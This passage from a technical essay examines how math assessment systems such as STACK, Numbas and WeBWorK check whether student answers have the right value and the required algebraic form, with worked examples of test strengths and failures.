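`SingleFrac` checks that the whole answer is a single fraction. According to STACK's *SingleFrac*, it accepts 2/n but rejects 2(1/n), which is a product, and (1 + 1/a)/a, which has a fraction inside a fraction. It also accepts (x − 1)/(x² − 1) for 1/(x + 1), even though the student hasn't cancelled the common factor.

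`LowestTerms` does not detect uncancelled algebraic fractions because it checks only fractions made of numbers. In STACK's *LowestTerms*, x²/x and 2x/(4t) both pass, while x^(2/4) fails because of the 2/4 in the exponent. The documentation recommends the function `lowesttermsp` for algebraic fractions. However, STACK's trial results for `AlgEquiv` show that this function also counts x²/x as being in lowest terms, probably because Maxima cancels the x before the function checks the fraction. A question author who plans to use `lowesttermsp` should first test it on an uncancelled fraction. `LowestTerms` also rejects 1/√3, with feedback telling the student to clear the root from the denominator, whether or not the teacher requires this.

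STACK's `Expanded` test compares the answer with the output of Maxima's `expand` command. It rejects x² − (a + b)x + ab, although textbooks often write the product (x − a)(x − b) this way. The student has to type x² − ax − bx + ab. The test wrongly accepts (a − x)^6000 as expanded. The developers list this as a known failure and comment that nobody would set such a question.

`LowestTerms` and `Expanded` ignore the key, so on their own they accept wrong values. If a student makes the common mistake of expanding (x + 1)² as x² + 1, `Expanded` returns true because the answer is an expanded polynomial. The author has to run `AlgEquiv` as well. Commercial products also check form and value separately. Instructure's *How do I use the isSimplified mathematical scoring method* shows that this method on its own marks 3,422 correct, because the number is in its simplest form, and explains how to combine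 it with an equivalence check. According to Wiris' *Answer validation settings (assertions)*, an answer has to match the expected value and satisfy every condition on form that the author has set.

STACK's `CompSquare` test checks the form and the value of an answer and reports on them separately. A student who types (x − 1)² + 1 for (x + 1)² + 1 is told that the form appears correct but the value doesn't match. The test also correctly accepts x² − 1 as a completed square, since it equals (x − 0)² − 1. But if a question draws its coefficients at random and the coefficient of x happens to be 0, students can type the question back and get the mark. The question author has to exclude 0 from the random values for that coefficient.

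### Five meanings of "factored"

Bradford and colleagues list at least five things a teacher might mean by "factor", using x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48 as their example:

| Meaning | Answer | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine factorisation | (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ + 12) | 2 |
| Irreducible over the integers | (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x⁴ + 12) | 3 |
| Irreducible over the real numbers | (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2∜3 x + 2√3)(x² − 2∜3 x + 2√3) | 4 |
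| Irreducible over the Gaussian integers (a + bi, with a and b whole numbers) | (x + 1 + i)(x + 1 − i)(x − 1 + i)(x − 1 − i)(x⁴ + 12) | 5 |
| Irreducible over the complex numbers | The same four linear factors, and four more of the form x ± ∜3(1 ± i) | 8 |

The first line comes from treating the polynomial as a quadratic in x⁴. The next step is harder to see because x⁴ + 4 looks irreducible. It is a difference of two squares, (x² + 2)² − (2x)², which factors as (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). The same method works on x⁴ + 12, but only with irrational coefficients, since x⁴ + 12 = (x² + 2√3)² − (2∜3 x)². This is why x⁴ + 12 factors over the real numbers but not over the integers.

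The instruction to "factor completely" is ambiguous unless it specifies which numbers are allowed as coefficients. The polynomial x⁴ + 12 factors over the real numbers but not over the Gaussian integers, while the reverse is true of x² + 2x + 2, so neither choice always gives the more complete factorization. Bradford and colleagues also consider an over-eager pupil who factors over the real numbers when the teacher wanted only integers.

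`FacForm` should reject the two-factor answer, because x⁴ + 4 can still be factored over the rational numbers. Its results for x² − 2 suggest that it would accept the over-eager pupil's answer. Whether that is fair depends on the wording of the question, which has to state what "factored" means. For a school class, "factors with whole-number coefficients, as far as possible" would be enough.

Bradford and colleagues suggest a way to give more informative marks. The software could factor the polynomial itself and match each of the student's factors with one of its own, or with a product of several, ignoring constant multiples. If a student factors x² − 1 as (1 − x)(1 + x), both factors match, one with a constant of −1. The constants multiply to −1 instead of 1, so the software can detect that the student found the right factors but made a sign error.

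### Patterns in Numbas

STACK's named tests are convenient if the required form is on the list. Numbas lets the question author describe the form instead. Numbas 4.0 introduced the pattern restriction, a template that the student's answer must match in addition to having the right value at the sampled points. Numbas' *Pattern-matching mathematical expressions* compares the method to regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, except that the method works on parse trees.

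Numbas' documentation gives these two patterns, the first for a completed square and the second for an answer with no unexpanded brackets:

```
(x+$n)^2+$n`?
`! m_anywhere(?*(? + ?`+))
```

In the first pattern, `$n` stands for any number, and the mark at the end makes the last number optional. Thus (x + 3)² + 5 matches, but x² + 6x + 14 doesn't, although the two are equal. In the second pattern, a question mark stands for any expression, and the pattern forbids a product in which one factor is a sum. Read literally, it rejects x(x + 1) but accepts (x + 1)², because a power isn't a product. An author who sets the expansion question should test the pattern on (x + 1)² before relying on it.

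Another pattern in Numbas' *Pattern-matching examples* requires a product of at least two factors, none equal to 1, which blocks 1 × (x² − 1). The documentation describes the pattern as a quick check and warns that it doesn't establish full factorisation, since 4 × 6 matches. Similarly, a student could pass the check with 2 × ((x² − 1)/2), which leaves x² − 1 unfactorised. `FacForm` is stronger here because it checks that each factor is irreducible, not just that the answer has the form of a product.

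The question author also decides what happens when an answer doesn't match the required form. Numbas can give a set percentage of the marks, warn students while they are typing, or refuse to accept the answer until they change it. With the last two settings, a student who has merely overlooked an instruction can correct the form without losing marks.

Patterns replaced older rules that checked the typed characters. An author could set a minimum or maximum length for the answer, or list strings that it had to contain or avoid. Numbas now calls these rules unreliable and keeps them only so that old questions still work. Two questions on its public site show how the rules go wrong.

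Numbas' *Completing the square* requires an answer to contain the strings `(x` and `)^2`. Suppose the expression is x² + 6x, so the key is (x + 3)² − 9. The answer `(3+x)^2-9` is a correct completed square but loses the mark because it doesn't contain `(x`. However, `(x+1)^2+4x-1` passes because it contains both strings and has the right value, even though the student hasn't completed the square.

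Numbas' *partial fractions* forbids the strings `)(` and `)*(` to make students write partial fractions. If the question is to split (5x + 7)/((x + 1)(x + 2)), the rule blocks anyone who types the fraction back unchanged. But it doesn't block `(5x+7)/(x^2+3x+2)`, which multiplies out the denominator, or `(5x+7)/(x+1)/(x+2)`, which divides twice, even though neither is in partial fractions.

Limiting an answer's length is no more reliable as a check on its form. A limit that fits (x + 3)² − 9 may be too short for (x + 12)² − 144, which could be the answer to another random version of the same question. Numbas also adds spaces before it counts characters, so `1+x` has a length of five.

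WebAssign gives question authors more freedom but also more work, because they write their own test as a statement in the computer algebra system Mathematica. The statement must be true for a correct answer. *Create mathPad Questions Using Algebraic Mode with Mathematica*, a WebAssign guide, recommends this method for telling factored answers from unfactored ones. In its main example, students have to give the equation of an ellipse in standard form, (x + 4)²/9 + (y − 5)²/5 = 1. The statement accepts the 1 on either side and rejects other arrangements.

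### Restricted contexts in WeBWorK

In a 2009 report for the American Mathematical Society, Lewis and Tucker wrote that WeBWorK could not be used for questions that required a particular simplification. Bradford and colleagues quote this claim as evidence that algebraic form had received little attention. The claim is true of WeBWorK's default test, which compares values at random points and so cannot distinguish 2x/6 from x/3.

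But authors can limit what students are able to type, because a WeBWorK context also specifies which functions and operations exist. If a question asks for the exact value of sin(π/4), for example, the author doesn't want students to type the sine back. These two lines from WeBWorK's documentation remove every function and then restore the square root:

```
Context()->functions->disable('All');
Context()->functions->enable('sqrt');
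```

A student can now type `sqrt(2)/2` but not `sin(pi/4)`. One ready-made context accepts numbers but no operations, so students have to finish the arithmetic by hand.

Students can often get around such restrictions by typing the same thing another way. If the author disables `sqrt`, students can still write √x as `x^(1/2)`, and if the author disables `abs`, they can still type `|x|`. To block `x^(1/2)`, the author has to restrict powers too. Removing powers completely would also prevent students from typing x², so WeBWorK has contexts that allow only certain powers. Multiplication has three internal versions and division has four, so to disable either operation the author has to remove all of its versions.

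In WeBWorK's *Restrict Answers to a Fraction*, the problem author removes every operation except division, so that students must work out the numerator and denominator. The restriction also applies to the answer key, which cannot contain a plus sign or a power, so the author has to calculate its denominator beforehand in Perl.

Restrictions can also rule out good answers. The sample problem in WeBWorK's *Factoring and Expanding Polynomials* uses a strict context for factored polynomials and allows only the exponents 0 and 1, so students have to type 3(x + 2)(x + 2) instead of the usual 3(x + 2)². The problem also can't have an irreducible quadratic factor such as x² + 1. `FacForm` allows both repeated factors written as powers and irreducible quadratics.

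WeBWorK's *Fraction Answer* has a setting that requires students to reduce fractions, so a student asked to simplify 6/4 can't enter 6/4 as the answer. In an earlier forum thread, *LimitedFraction*, Yoshiwara reported that the checker in one of the fraction contexts correctly rejected −8/6 when the key was −4/3 but accepted −8/2 for −4 and 0/5 for 0. It seems the checker did not require reduced form when the key was a whole number.

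### Redefining arithmetic to reveal form

Jordan writes in *Packaging some code* that the fraction context also can't require a student to reduce 2x/6 to x/3. Jordan was using a solution by Davide Cervone, the WeBWorK developer, that keeps the random points but changes the arithmetic. Later problems load it as a macro file named `bizarroArithmetic`.

The code first compares the student's answer with the key in the ordinary way, and a wrong value fails at this stage. If the values agree, the code gives division a new meaning, deletes the stored values and compares the two formulas again. Under the new meaning,

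a/b becomes a / (b³(2 + sin b)).

Expressions that are equal only because of the usual rules for cancelling now have different values:

| Typed answer | Ordinary division | Redefined division |
|---|---|---|
| `x/3` | 0.3333x | 0.0173x |
| `2x/6` | 0.3333x | 0.0054x |
| `(1/3)*x` | 0.3333x | 0.0173x |

A student who types `2x/6` passes the first comparison but fails the second, and gets a message that the answer isn't simplified, while a student who types `(1/3)*x` passes both. Reordering terms or factors doesn't affect the result, because addition and multiplication are still treated as commutative.

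Since 2 + sin b always lies between 1 and 3, the formula never adds a division by zero. The sine also prevents unwanted matches. If a/b simply became a/b³, then (x/2)/3 and x/6 would still agree, since 2³ × 3³ = 6³, and the software would fail to detect a fraction within a fraction.

The method also handles algebraic fractions. It distinguishes the uncancelled fraction (x − 1)/(x² − 1), which STACK's `SingleFrac` accepts, from 1/(x + 1). But it can't distinguish x/3 + 1/3 from (x + 1)/3, because the new division still treats each part of a numerator in the same way. It also ignores how the student writes a denominator, so 1/(x² − 1) and 1/((x − 1)(x + 1)) match. An author who cares about these differences has to redefine other operations as well.

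Jordan tried to do the same for powers, so that students would have to answer 16² and not 256, but got a syntax error. Other authors had trouble fitting the method to their questions. In *Feedback issue on set and compound statement*, Seeburger used it in a November 2014 problem about equations such as n + 1/n = 10/3. The solutions to this equation are 1/3 and 3, but when a student entered {2/6, 3}, WeBWorK displayed a message to simplify each number, including the 3. Seeburger traced this to checking the elements one at a time, and the solution was to compare the whole set at once and show a single message.

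A later problem in the shared library redefines addition and multiplication as well as division. Balogh, in *bizarroArithmetic*, found that the problem wouldn't accept a plus sign in the answer and that the sign was missing from the displayed solution. Glenn Rice replied that the problem's code caused this by redefining two versions of the plus sign that don't exist. Multiplication does have versions with a space before or after the sign, so the problem's author had probably assumed that addition did too.

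Lewis and Tucker's remark is out of date. WeBWorK's current sample problems include factored polynomials, expanded polynomials and disabled functions, and Cervone's method extends sampling to simplification. But WeBWorK has no general test for "simplified", so a question's author has to choose a context or redefine an operation for each kind of unfinished answer the question should reject.

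## Checking a property when there is no single right answer

If a question asks for a point on the line x + y = 5, the answers (0, 5), (1, 4) and (2.5, 2.5) are all correct. These are different values, so an equivalence test can't match them all to a single key, and no author could list every point. The software can instead check whether the answer has the required property, here by adding the coordinates and comparing the sum with 5.

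A property check like this needs no list of acceptable forms. But it accepts any answer that has the property, including answers the author would have ruled out had they thought of them. The author therefore has to write down every requirement, even those a human marker would take for granted.

### Points, intervals and matrices

WeBWorK lets authors replace the usual comparison with a custom checker, a short piece of Perl that receives the student's answer and returns a mark between 0 and 1. For a point on x + y = a, where a is a random number, the working part is two lines:

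```
my ($sx,$sy) = $student->value;
return ($sx + $sy == $a ? 1 : 0);
```

WeBWorK runs the checker only after confirming that the answer is a point, so the author doesn't have to handle missing brackets. The author still has to supply a correct solution, because students can see it after the due date. The author also has to switch off the usual hints about which coordinate is right, because they would compare the student's point with that one sample.

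A harder version asks for three distinct points on x + y = 5. If the checker only counted points on the line, a student could type (0, 5) three times and get full marks. WeBWorK's example therefore compares each point with all the earlier ones. It gives no marks for a repeated point and displays a message, and it tests only new points against the equation. The example also withholds these messages when a student presses the preview button, because the preview would otherwise reveal which points are right before the student submits.

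In another WeBWorK example, students must give a union of disjoint intervals that contains 0 and 5 and is larger than the set {0, 5}. The checker tests those two conditions but not whether each part is an interval, so it accepts {0} ∪ (4, 6), where the first part is a single number. By default, WeBWorK also requires students to merge intervals that touch, which the question doesn't mention, so it flags (−1, 1] ∪ (1, 6) even though the two intervals are disjoint. The documentation points out both problems and leaves the question's author to deal with them.

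In DigitalEd's *Author a Maple syntax sub-type*, one Möbius question reads "Give an invertible matrix." The grading code calculates the determinant and checks that it is numeric and not zero. Maple's `numeric` type covers whole numbers, fractions and decimals, but not exact roots. The code will therefore reject a diagonal matrix with entries √2 and 1, even though it is invertible, because its determinant is √2.

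### Solutions of an equation

When students have to solve an equation, STACK's *Asking students to solve equations* recommends two separate checks rather than comparing their set of solutions with the correct set. The answer is correct if every number in it satisfies the equation, and complete if no solution is missing.

The example is 2x² + 11x − 5/4 = 0, whose solutions are (−11 ± √131)/4. To check correctness, the author's code substitutes each of the student's numbers for x in the left-hand side, and `AlgEquiv` compares the list of results with a list of zeros of the same length. The same substitution can identify which entries are wrong, for use in the feedback. Because the test simplifies each result separately, it avoids the trouble `AlgEquiv` has with roots inside sets.

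The empty set {} passes the first check because it has no wrong entries, and an answer with only one of the two roots also passes. The second check therefore counts the entries and reports a missing solution if the teacher's answer has more than the student's.

This count includes duplicates because the code converts the student's answer to a list. As the code is written, a student who finds one root and enters it twice in a list would pass both checks. WeBWorK's guard against repeated points prevents this. Turning the simplified list into a set before counting would fix the problem.

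Some teachers, though, expect students to enter repeated roots, such as entering 3 twice for (x − 3)² = 0. STACK's documentation notes that the natural structure for this is a bag, a collection that ignores order but keeps repeats, but Maxima has only lists and sets. A question author who wants repeated roots in a set must turn off simplification in the response tree, or STACK will merge the two 3s before it counts them.

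### Antiderivatives and the constant of integration

Software can check an antiderivative by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand, as AiM did in 2000. But differentiation removes any constant term, so x³/3, x³/3 + 1 and x³/3 + c all pass as antiderivatives of x², and many teachers give full marks only to the last.

STACK's original integration test, `Int`, checks the derivative and the constant together. STACK's *Calculus answer tests* calls making it work in general a very difficult challenge. Version 4.9.0 added two simpler tests that divide the job. `Antidiff` checks only that the student's answer and the key have equivalent derivatives, and `AddConst` checks only that the answer contains an added constant. The trial results in STACK's *Int*, STACK's *Antidiff* and STACK's *AddConst* include these answers for the key x³/3:

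| Student's answer | `Int` | `Antidiff` | `AddConst` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³/3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| x³/3 + 1 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| x³/3 + c | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| x³/3 − c | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| (x³ + c)/3 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| x³/3 + c + k | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| x³/3 + c² | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| x³/3 + c³ | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| cx³/3 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

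An author who wants to check both properties runs `Antidiff` first and then `AddConst`. `AddConst` is no use alone because it does not check the rest of the answer. For example, it accepts 4x cos(x⁵⁰/π) + c when the key is x cos(x¹²/π) + c.

By default `AddConst` is too strict about the form of the constant. The expressions −c, c/3 and c³ each take every real value as c varies over the real numbers, so adding any of them describes every antiderivative. The option `NONSTRICT` accepts any added term in the new variable, so it would also accept c², which is never negative and therefore leaves out the antiderivatives with a negative constant.

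`Int` can mark answers wrongly when the integral contains another letter. For x^(k+1)/(k+1), it rejects the correct answer (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1) + c and reports a strange constant of integration. If the student leaves out the c, `Int` accepts the answer, apparently because it treats −1/(k + 1) as the constant. STACK's developers list both results as known failures. With `AddConst`, the author has to name k as a letter to ignore, or the test reports that it has found several constants.

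Some courses write the integral of 1/x as ln|x| + c and others as ln x + c. If the key contains the absolute value, `Int` requires the student to use it too. If the key doesn't, students may use it or leave it out, but they have to be consistent, so `Int` rejects ln|x − 3| + ln(x + 3) + c. `Antidiff` accepts every version.

Differentiation also avoids some of `AlgEquiv`'s false rejections. `Int` accepts asinh(x) + c when the key is ln(x + √(x² + 1)). It still rejects ln|x² − 9| + c when the key is ln|x − 3| + ln|x + 3|, although `Antidiff` accepts that answer. `Int` also rejects ½ ln|x + 3| + c when the key is ½ ln|2x + 6| + c, although the two differ only by the number ½ ln 2. The `FORMAL` option makes `Int` accept this answer, but then `Int` also accepts answers with no constant of integration.

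Two functions can have the same derivative formula without both being antiderivatives of it everywhere. Beaudin (2026), in *Be careful when adding an integration constant*, points out that the theorem that two antiderivatives differ by a constant applies to a continuous function on an interval. In STACK's trial results, `Int` accepts arctan((x − 1)/(x + 1)) + c when the key is arctan x. Both have the derivative 1/(1 + x²), but the accepted answer jumps at x = −1. A student who uses it to find the area under 1/(1 + x²) from −2 to 0 will get about −2.03 instead of about 1.11.

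The feedback can be puzzling even when the mark is right. STACK gives the `Int` test the student's answer and the key, but not the question, so the test recovers the integrand by differentiating the key. If the question was to integrate x·e^(5x+7), the student may read that the derivative of their answer should equal a sum of two fractions, which is equivalent to the integrand but which they have never seen. The question's author can prevent this by giving the test the original integrand.

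Other systems ignore the constant in a simpler way that can accept wrong answers. MITx's *Comparer Functions*, part of the mitxgraders documentation, suggests a setting for indefinite integrals that gives full credit to any answer linearly related to the key. By that description, 5x³ would get full credit when the key is x³/3, because it is 15 times the key. The same tool has an `offset` option for answers that differ from the key by an added constant, which seems the better choice.

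### The equation of a plane

Many questions have an equation as their answer, and multiplying an equation by a nonzero number doesn't change its solutions. In DigitalEd's example for Möbius, students find the plane through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (a, b, c), where a, b and c are random whole numbers from 1 to 5, and write it in the form Ax + By + Cz + D = 0. The grading code is one line:

```
evalb( lhs($RESPONSE)=lhs($ANSWER) or lhs($RESPONSE)=-1*(lhs($ANSWER)) );
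```

The code accepts an answer whose left-hand side is the same as the key's or is its negative. Suppose the third point is (1, 2, 2). Möbius calculates the key from a cross product and gets −2x + 2 − 2y + 2z = 0. A student who divides by −2 will answer

x + y − z − 1 = 0.

All three points satisfy this equation, and it has the requested form, but the code rejects it. The key has a common factor in 37 of the 125 possible versions of the question, and in each of them a student who cancels that factor loses the mark.

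The code also doesn't check the right-hand side, so it accepts −2x + 2 − 2y + 2z = 5, which describes a parallel plane that contains none of the three points.

The author could instead substitute the three points into the student's equation. This test would accept every multiple of the key, but also 0 = 0, which is true at all points, and the equation of any curved surface that passes through the three points. The code would also have to check that the equation is linear and that at least one of x, y and z has a nonzero coefficient.

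### Comparing equations by their ratio

STACK's `AlgEquiv` has a general method for this. STACK moves everything in each equation to one side, which gives two expressions, and divides one by the other:

```
numberp( (lhs(ex1)-rhs(ex1))/(lhs(ex2)-rhs(ex2)) )
```

If the ratio simplifies to a number, the equations are equivalent. For the plane, (x + y − z − 1)/(−2x + 2 − 2y + 2z) is −1/2, so this rule would accept the student's answer. If the right-hand side were 5, the ratio would still contain x, y and z, and the answer would fail.

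STACK never solves the equations, which may be impossible for complicated ones. It also doesn't need to find points on and off a curve, as Numbas does when it compares equations by sampling. STACK's *Answer test results* shows that the test rejects y = √(1 − x²) for the circle x² + y² = 1. That equation describes only half the circle, but it passes with Numbas' sample generator.

The method counts repeated roots. For (x − 2)² = 0 and x = 2, the ratio (x − 2)²/(x − 2) simplifies to x − 2, which isn't a number. STACK therefore treats the two equations as different, although 2 is the only solution of both. An author who doesn't care about multiplicity needs a separate test.

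The ratio can also contain a factor that is never zero. The equations s²·e^(st) = 0 and s² = 0 have the same double root, but the test rejects the pair because their ratio is e^(st). The test correctly rejects ax = ay as equivalent to x = y, since a could be zero, and accepts "a = 0 or x = y" as equivalent to ax = ay.

Fractions cause a small error in the other direction, because STACK compares only numerators. It accepts 1/x + 1/y = 2 as equivalent to y = x/(2x − 1). The point (0, 0) satisfies the second equation, but substituting it into the first means dividing by zero.

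A student can pass these checks without solving anything. If the question is to solve x² = 4 and the key is "x = 2 or x = −2", a student can type x² = 4 back and pass. STACK's `SysEquiv` has the same limitation. It uses an algebraic method called Gröbner bases to decide whether two systems of polynomial equations have the same solutions. The question author has to add a check that the answer is in solved form.

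### Checking a solution line by line

Students who solve an equation on paper write a series of equations, each of which should have the same solutions as the one before. STACK can check the whole series. *Reasoning by equivalence* (Sangwin, 2019) defines a correct argument as a list of expressions or equations that are all equivalent. Sangwin found that STACK could award 27 per cent of the marks on the 2015 Scottish Higher mathematics papers for this kind of reasoning, following the official mark scheme exactly.

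STACK has two tests for line-by-line working. `EquivReasoning` checks that all the lines are equivalent. `EquivFirst` also checks that the first line matches the teacher's, apart from the order of terms, so that students can't solve an easier equation instead. STACK puts a symbol between each line and the next. Under `EquivFirst`, a student who goes from x² = 4 to x = 2 gets a red backwards arrow (⇐) and fails, because the second line implies the first but omits the root x = −2. A student who goes from x² − 6x + 9 = 0 to x = 3 passes, with the note "Same roots". The line-by-line tests are more lenient here than the ratio test because, as Sangwin explains, teachers have no agreed way of writing a double root.

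Students may find the tests strict in other ways. According to STACK's *Equivalence reasoning input*, they have to write `x=1 or x=2`, not `x=1,2`. They can't cancel a term that might be zero or take square roots of both sides. Authors can set the option `assume_pos` to ignore negative solutions, which suits questions about rearranging a formula whose letters all stand for positive quantities.

Sangwin tried the system with the equation √(3x + 4) = 2 + √(x + 2). The usual method is to square both sides twice, which gives x = 7 and x = −1, but only 7 satisfies the original equation. In an earlier trial on paper with 175 engineering students, 85 used this method and only 24 of them checked their answers in the original equation. Another 18 squared the right-hand side wrongly and got x = 1.

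For the online trial, Sangwin set the equation in a first-year calculus course with 568 students, and at least 477 submitted an attempt that STACK could read. They gave 387 different responses, only 15 of which came from more than one student. No author could have prepared a list of model solutions to match them, which is a good argument for checking a property instead. Students who wrote at least three lines averaged 8.0 lines, compared with about 14 for correct solutions on paper. Sangwin thinks they probably tidied their work before submitting it, since they could easily delete lines.

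The trial also showed that an equivalence check alone accepts incomplete answers. Thirty-three students typed only the equation. A single line is trivially equivalent to itself, so the question needs a separate check that the last line is a solution. Another 33 typed the equation and then x = 7, which is correct and equivalent to the first line but shows no working. STACK's *Equivalence input assessent* confirms that the tests do not take step size into account. A teacher who wants to see working has to require a minimum number of lines or a particular line, such as the factored form of a quadratic. STACK has a function that searches the student's lines for a required expression.

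The opposite problem is that the usual way to solve this equation is not a chain of equivalences. Squaring can add a root, which the student then has to discard. In one attempt that Sangwin reproduces, STACK flagged both squarings and the last line, which dropped a root without explanation. A teacher would probably object only to the missing explanation.

Equivalent lines can even be nonsense as an argument. Sangwin gives this example:

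1. x² − 6x + 9 = 0
2. (x − 5)(x − 1) = −2 × 2
3. x − 5 = −2 or x − 1 = 2
4. x = 3

Every line has 3 as its only solution, so the lines are equivalent. But line 3 doesn't follow from line 2 by any valid rule, since many other pairs of numbers multiply to −4. Sangwin remarks that good examples of such nonsense are surprisingly hard to find. The tests also accept correct lines in a scrambled order, and he leaves the question of how much this matters in practice to further trials.

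STACK is deliberately lenient about domains, the values for which an expression is defined. STACK's *Reasoning by equivalence* gives the example of a student who clears the fractions from

5x/(2x + 1) − 3/(x + 1) = 1

and writes 5x(x + 1) − 3(2x + 1) = (x + 1)(2x + 1). The first equation excludes x = −1 and x = −1/2, where a denominator is zero, and the second doesn't. STACK displays the excluded values beside the first line but still marks the two lines as equivalent, and its documentation says that it "quietly condones" such enlargements.

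No harm results in this example, because the solutions are 2 and −2/3. But (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 has no solution, since the left-hand side is undefined at x = 1 and nonzero everywhere else. If the line-by-line tests simplify fractions as `AlgEquiv` does, a student can write x − 1 = 0 on the next line, conclude that x = 1, and pass.

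## From test results to marks

An answer test returns true or false, but a student's mark also depends on how the software interpreted the typed answer and what value the question's author gave each result. STACK interprets, tests and marks answers in separate stages. A student's answer to "Factor x² − 5x + 6" goes through all of them.

### Validation

Suppose a student types `(2-x)*(3-x` and forgets the last bracket. STACK classes the answer as invalid, displays an error message and deducts no marks. The student adds the bracket and presses the check button. The answer is now valid, and STACK displays it in ordinary notation as (2 − x)(3 − x). By default, marking begins only when the student presses the button again.

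The extra step can help students catch mistakes that aren't syntax errors. A student who means (x + 1)/2 may type `x+1/2`, which is valid but wrong, and will see x + ½ on the screen before losing any marks. STACK's *Answer assessment*, a help page for students, says that they never lose marks for syntax errors, but that a valid expression may not be what they meant. STACK's developers separated validity from correctness because they think it unfair to penalise a student for typing `sinx` instead of `sin(x)`.

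Question authors can widen the definition of an invalid answer. According to STACK's *Inputs*, they can ban decimals, insist on fractions in lowest terms, or refuse an expression when the key is an equation. Banning decimals removes the need to guess whether 0.33 stands for 1/3. In the factoring question, the author should forbid the word `factor`. STACK automatically forbids variable names from the author's code, because one of those variables may contain the key.

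A refusal also gives the student a hint. If STACK refuses 6/4 because it isn't in lowest terms, the student can change it to 3/2 without losing marks. That is reasonable in a question about integration, but not in one about cancelling fractions, where the author should check for lowest terms in the response tree instead.

### A response tree for one question

STACK runs a response tree once the student has submitted valid answers to all the inputs the tree uses. According to STACK's *Potential response trees*, each node in the tree applies one answer test and has a true branch and a false branch. A branch can change the score, give feedback, record a note for the teacher, and either lead to another node or end the process.

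Three nodes are enough for the factoring question:

| Node | Test | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `AlgEquiv`, with key (x − 2)(x − 3) | Go to node 2 | Go to node 3 |
| 2 | `FacForm`, with key (x − 2)(x − 3) | Score 1 | Score 0, with feedback that the expression still needs factoring |
| 3 | `FacForm`, with key (x + 2)(x + 3) | Score 0.5, with feedback to check the signs | Score 0 |

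Three answers take three different routes through it:

| Student's answer | What is right or wrong | Notes for the teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(2-x)*(3-x)` | Right value, right form | `prt1-1-T`, `prt1-2-T` | 1 |
| `x^2-5*x+6` | Right value, wrong form | `prt1-1-T`, `prt1-2-F` | 0 |
| `(x+2)*(x+3)` | Known mistake with signs | `prt1-1-F`, `prt1-3-T` | 0.5 |

In these notes, `prt1` is the name of the tree, the number is the node, and the letter is the branch. The first answer passes even though both its factors have opposite signs to those in the key. STACK's trial results for `FacForm` include this pair.

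`FacForm` checks value as well as form, so node 2 could identify fully correct answers without node 1. But `FacForm` returns false for both of the other answers, and a tree branches only on the result, so node 1 is used to separate them.

Node 3 should not use `AlgEquiv`, because that test would give half marks for x² + 5x + 6, which a student could get by miscopying a sign and factoring nothing. The question author should also switch off the automatic feedback at this node, because the test takes (x + 2)(x + 3) as the correct answer. Otherwise, a student who typed x² + 5x + 6 would be told only that it isn't factored, as if it were equivalent to the right answer.

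The question's author decides the scores. Here a wrong answer earns more than an expression with the right value, because a student who types the question back has done none of the task. STACK's tutorial *Authoring quick start 3* also uses `FacForm` as the second test, but neither of that test's branches changes the score, so that an expanded answer can receive a comment without a penalty.

STACK also applies a penalty for each different, valid attempt that isn't completely right, and its *Feedback* gives the default as 0.1. A student who makes the sign error and then answers correctly therefore gets 0.9. STACK keeps the best result after penalties, so a further attempt can't lower the mark.

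Because of this, STACK's documentation questions partial credit in practice exercises. Its example is an integral without the constant of integration. A score of 0, with a small penalty and a chance to try again, encourages students to read the feedback, whereas partial credit suits an exam in which they get no feedback and no second attempt. By that reasoning, the 0.5 for the sign error suits an exam but should probably be 0 in homework.

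A tree can also use the answers to several parts of a question. Suppose part (b) asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A student who answered (x + 2)(x + 3) in part (a) will probably give −2 and −3. The tree for part (b) can check these numbers against the student's own factors and give credit for the second step without penalizing the first mistake again.

### When a test fails to run

After a false result, the tree follows the false branch, and the student gets whatever score the author set for that branch. A fail result means that the test broke down, so it gives no information about the answer.

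The trial results for STACK's *AlgEquivNouns* include both failures and false results. If the answer is 1/0 and the key is 1, the test fails and the student gets a message to alert the teacher. If the answer is an unevaluated derivative dy/dx and the key is 0, the test runs and returns false. Other failures in the same table come from faults in the question: a key of 1/0, an empty key, and a substitution that Maxima can't carry out.

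A tree has no third branch for these cases. An error at a node stops the tree, and the student sees an error message. STACK also adds the flag `[RUNTIME_ERROR]` to its record of the response, which helps the teacher find the students affected. STACK's *Error trapping* states that students should not normally be penalised when a question breaks in this way.

Some errors, though, come from a wrong answer. Suppose students have to solve (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0, and the author checks each answer by substituting it for x. The only solution is −1. An answer of 1 causes a division by zero, and if this happens at a node, the tree stops instead of marking the answer wrong. Authors can avoid this by doing the substitution in the feedback variables, a piece of code that STACK runs before the tree. An error there doesn't stop the tree, so the author can add a condition that marks the answer wrong.

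Authors can also stop a tree deliberately in the feedback variables, which is useful when a question asks for up to three examples and a student gives two. STACK then treats the third answer as blank, with no score and no penalty, and records `prt1-bail` so that the teacher can tell this case from an error.

### Type warnings and lists in WeBWorK

WeBWorK checks an answer's type as part of marking. By default, a student who types a vector when the correct answer is a number gets a warning that the type is wrong.

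Such messages can reveal part of the solution. Suppose the key is the interval (−∞, 3] and a student types (−∞, 3), which leaves out the endpoint. If the author entered the key as a single interval, the student learns that the type of interval is wrong, and therefore that the answer is a single interval. If the author entered the key as a list with one item, this message doesn't appear. Similarly, when the key is the word NONE, a student who types numbers gets a type warning if the key is a plain string, but only ordinary messages about wrong entries if it is a list. WeBWorK's documentation advises authors to use the single-answer checker when students already know there is only one answer, and the list checker otherwise.

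Lists can also earn partial credit. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the correct answer is the list 2, 3, in either order unless the problem's author requires a particular one. With partial credit on, a student who types only 2 gets part of the mark. WeBWorK can also tell the student that the list is too short, but only if every entry so far is right. By default, both features are on only when students are allowed to see which of their answers are correct.

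In STACK, the author would build this from separate nodes for wrong and missing solutions. That takes more work, but the author can then give a wrong root and a missing root different scores and feedback.

### Published tables of test results

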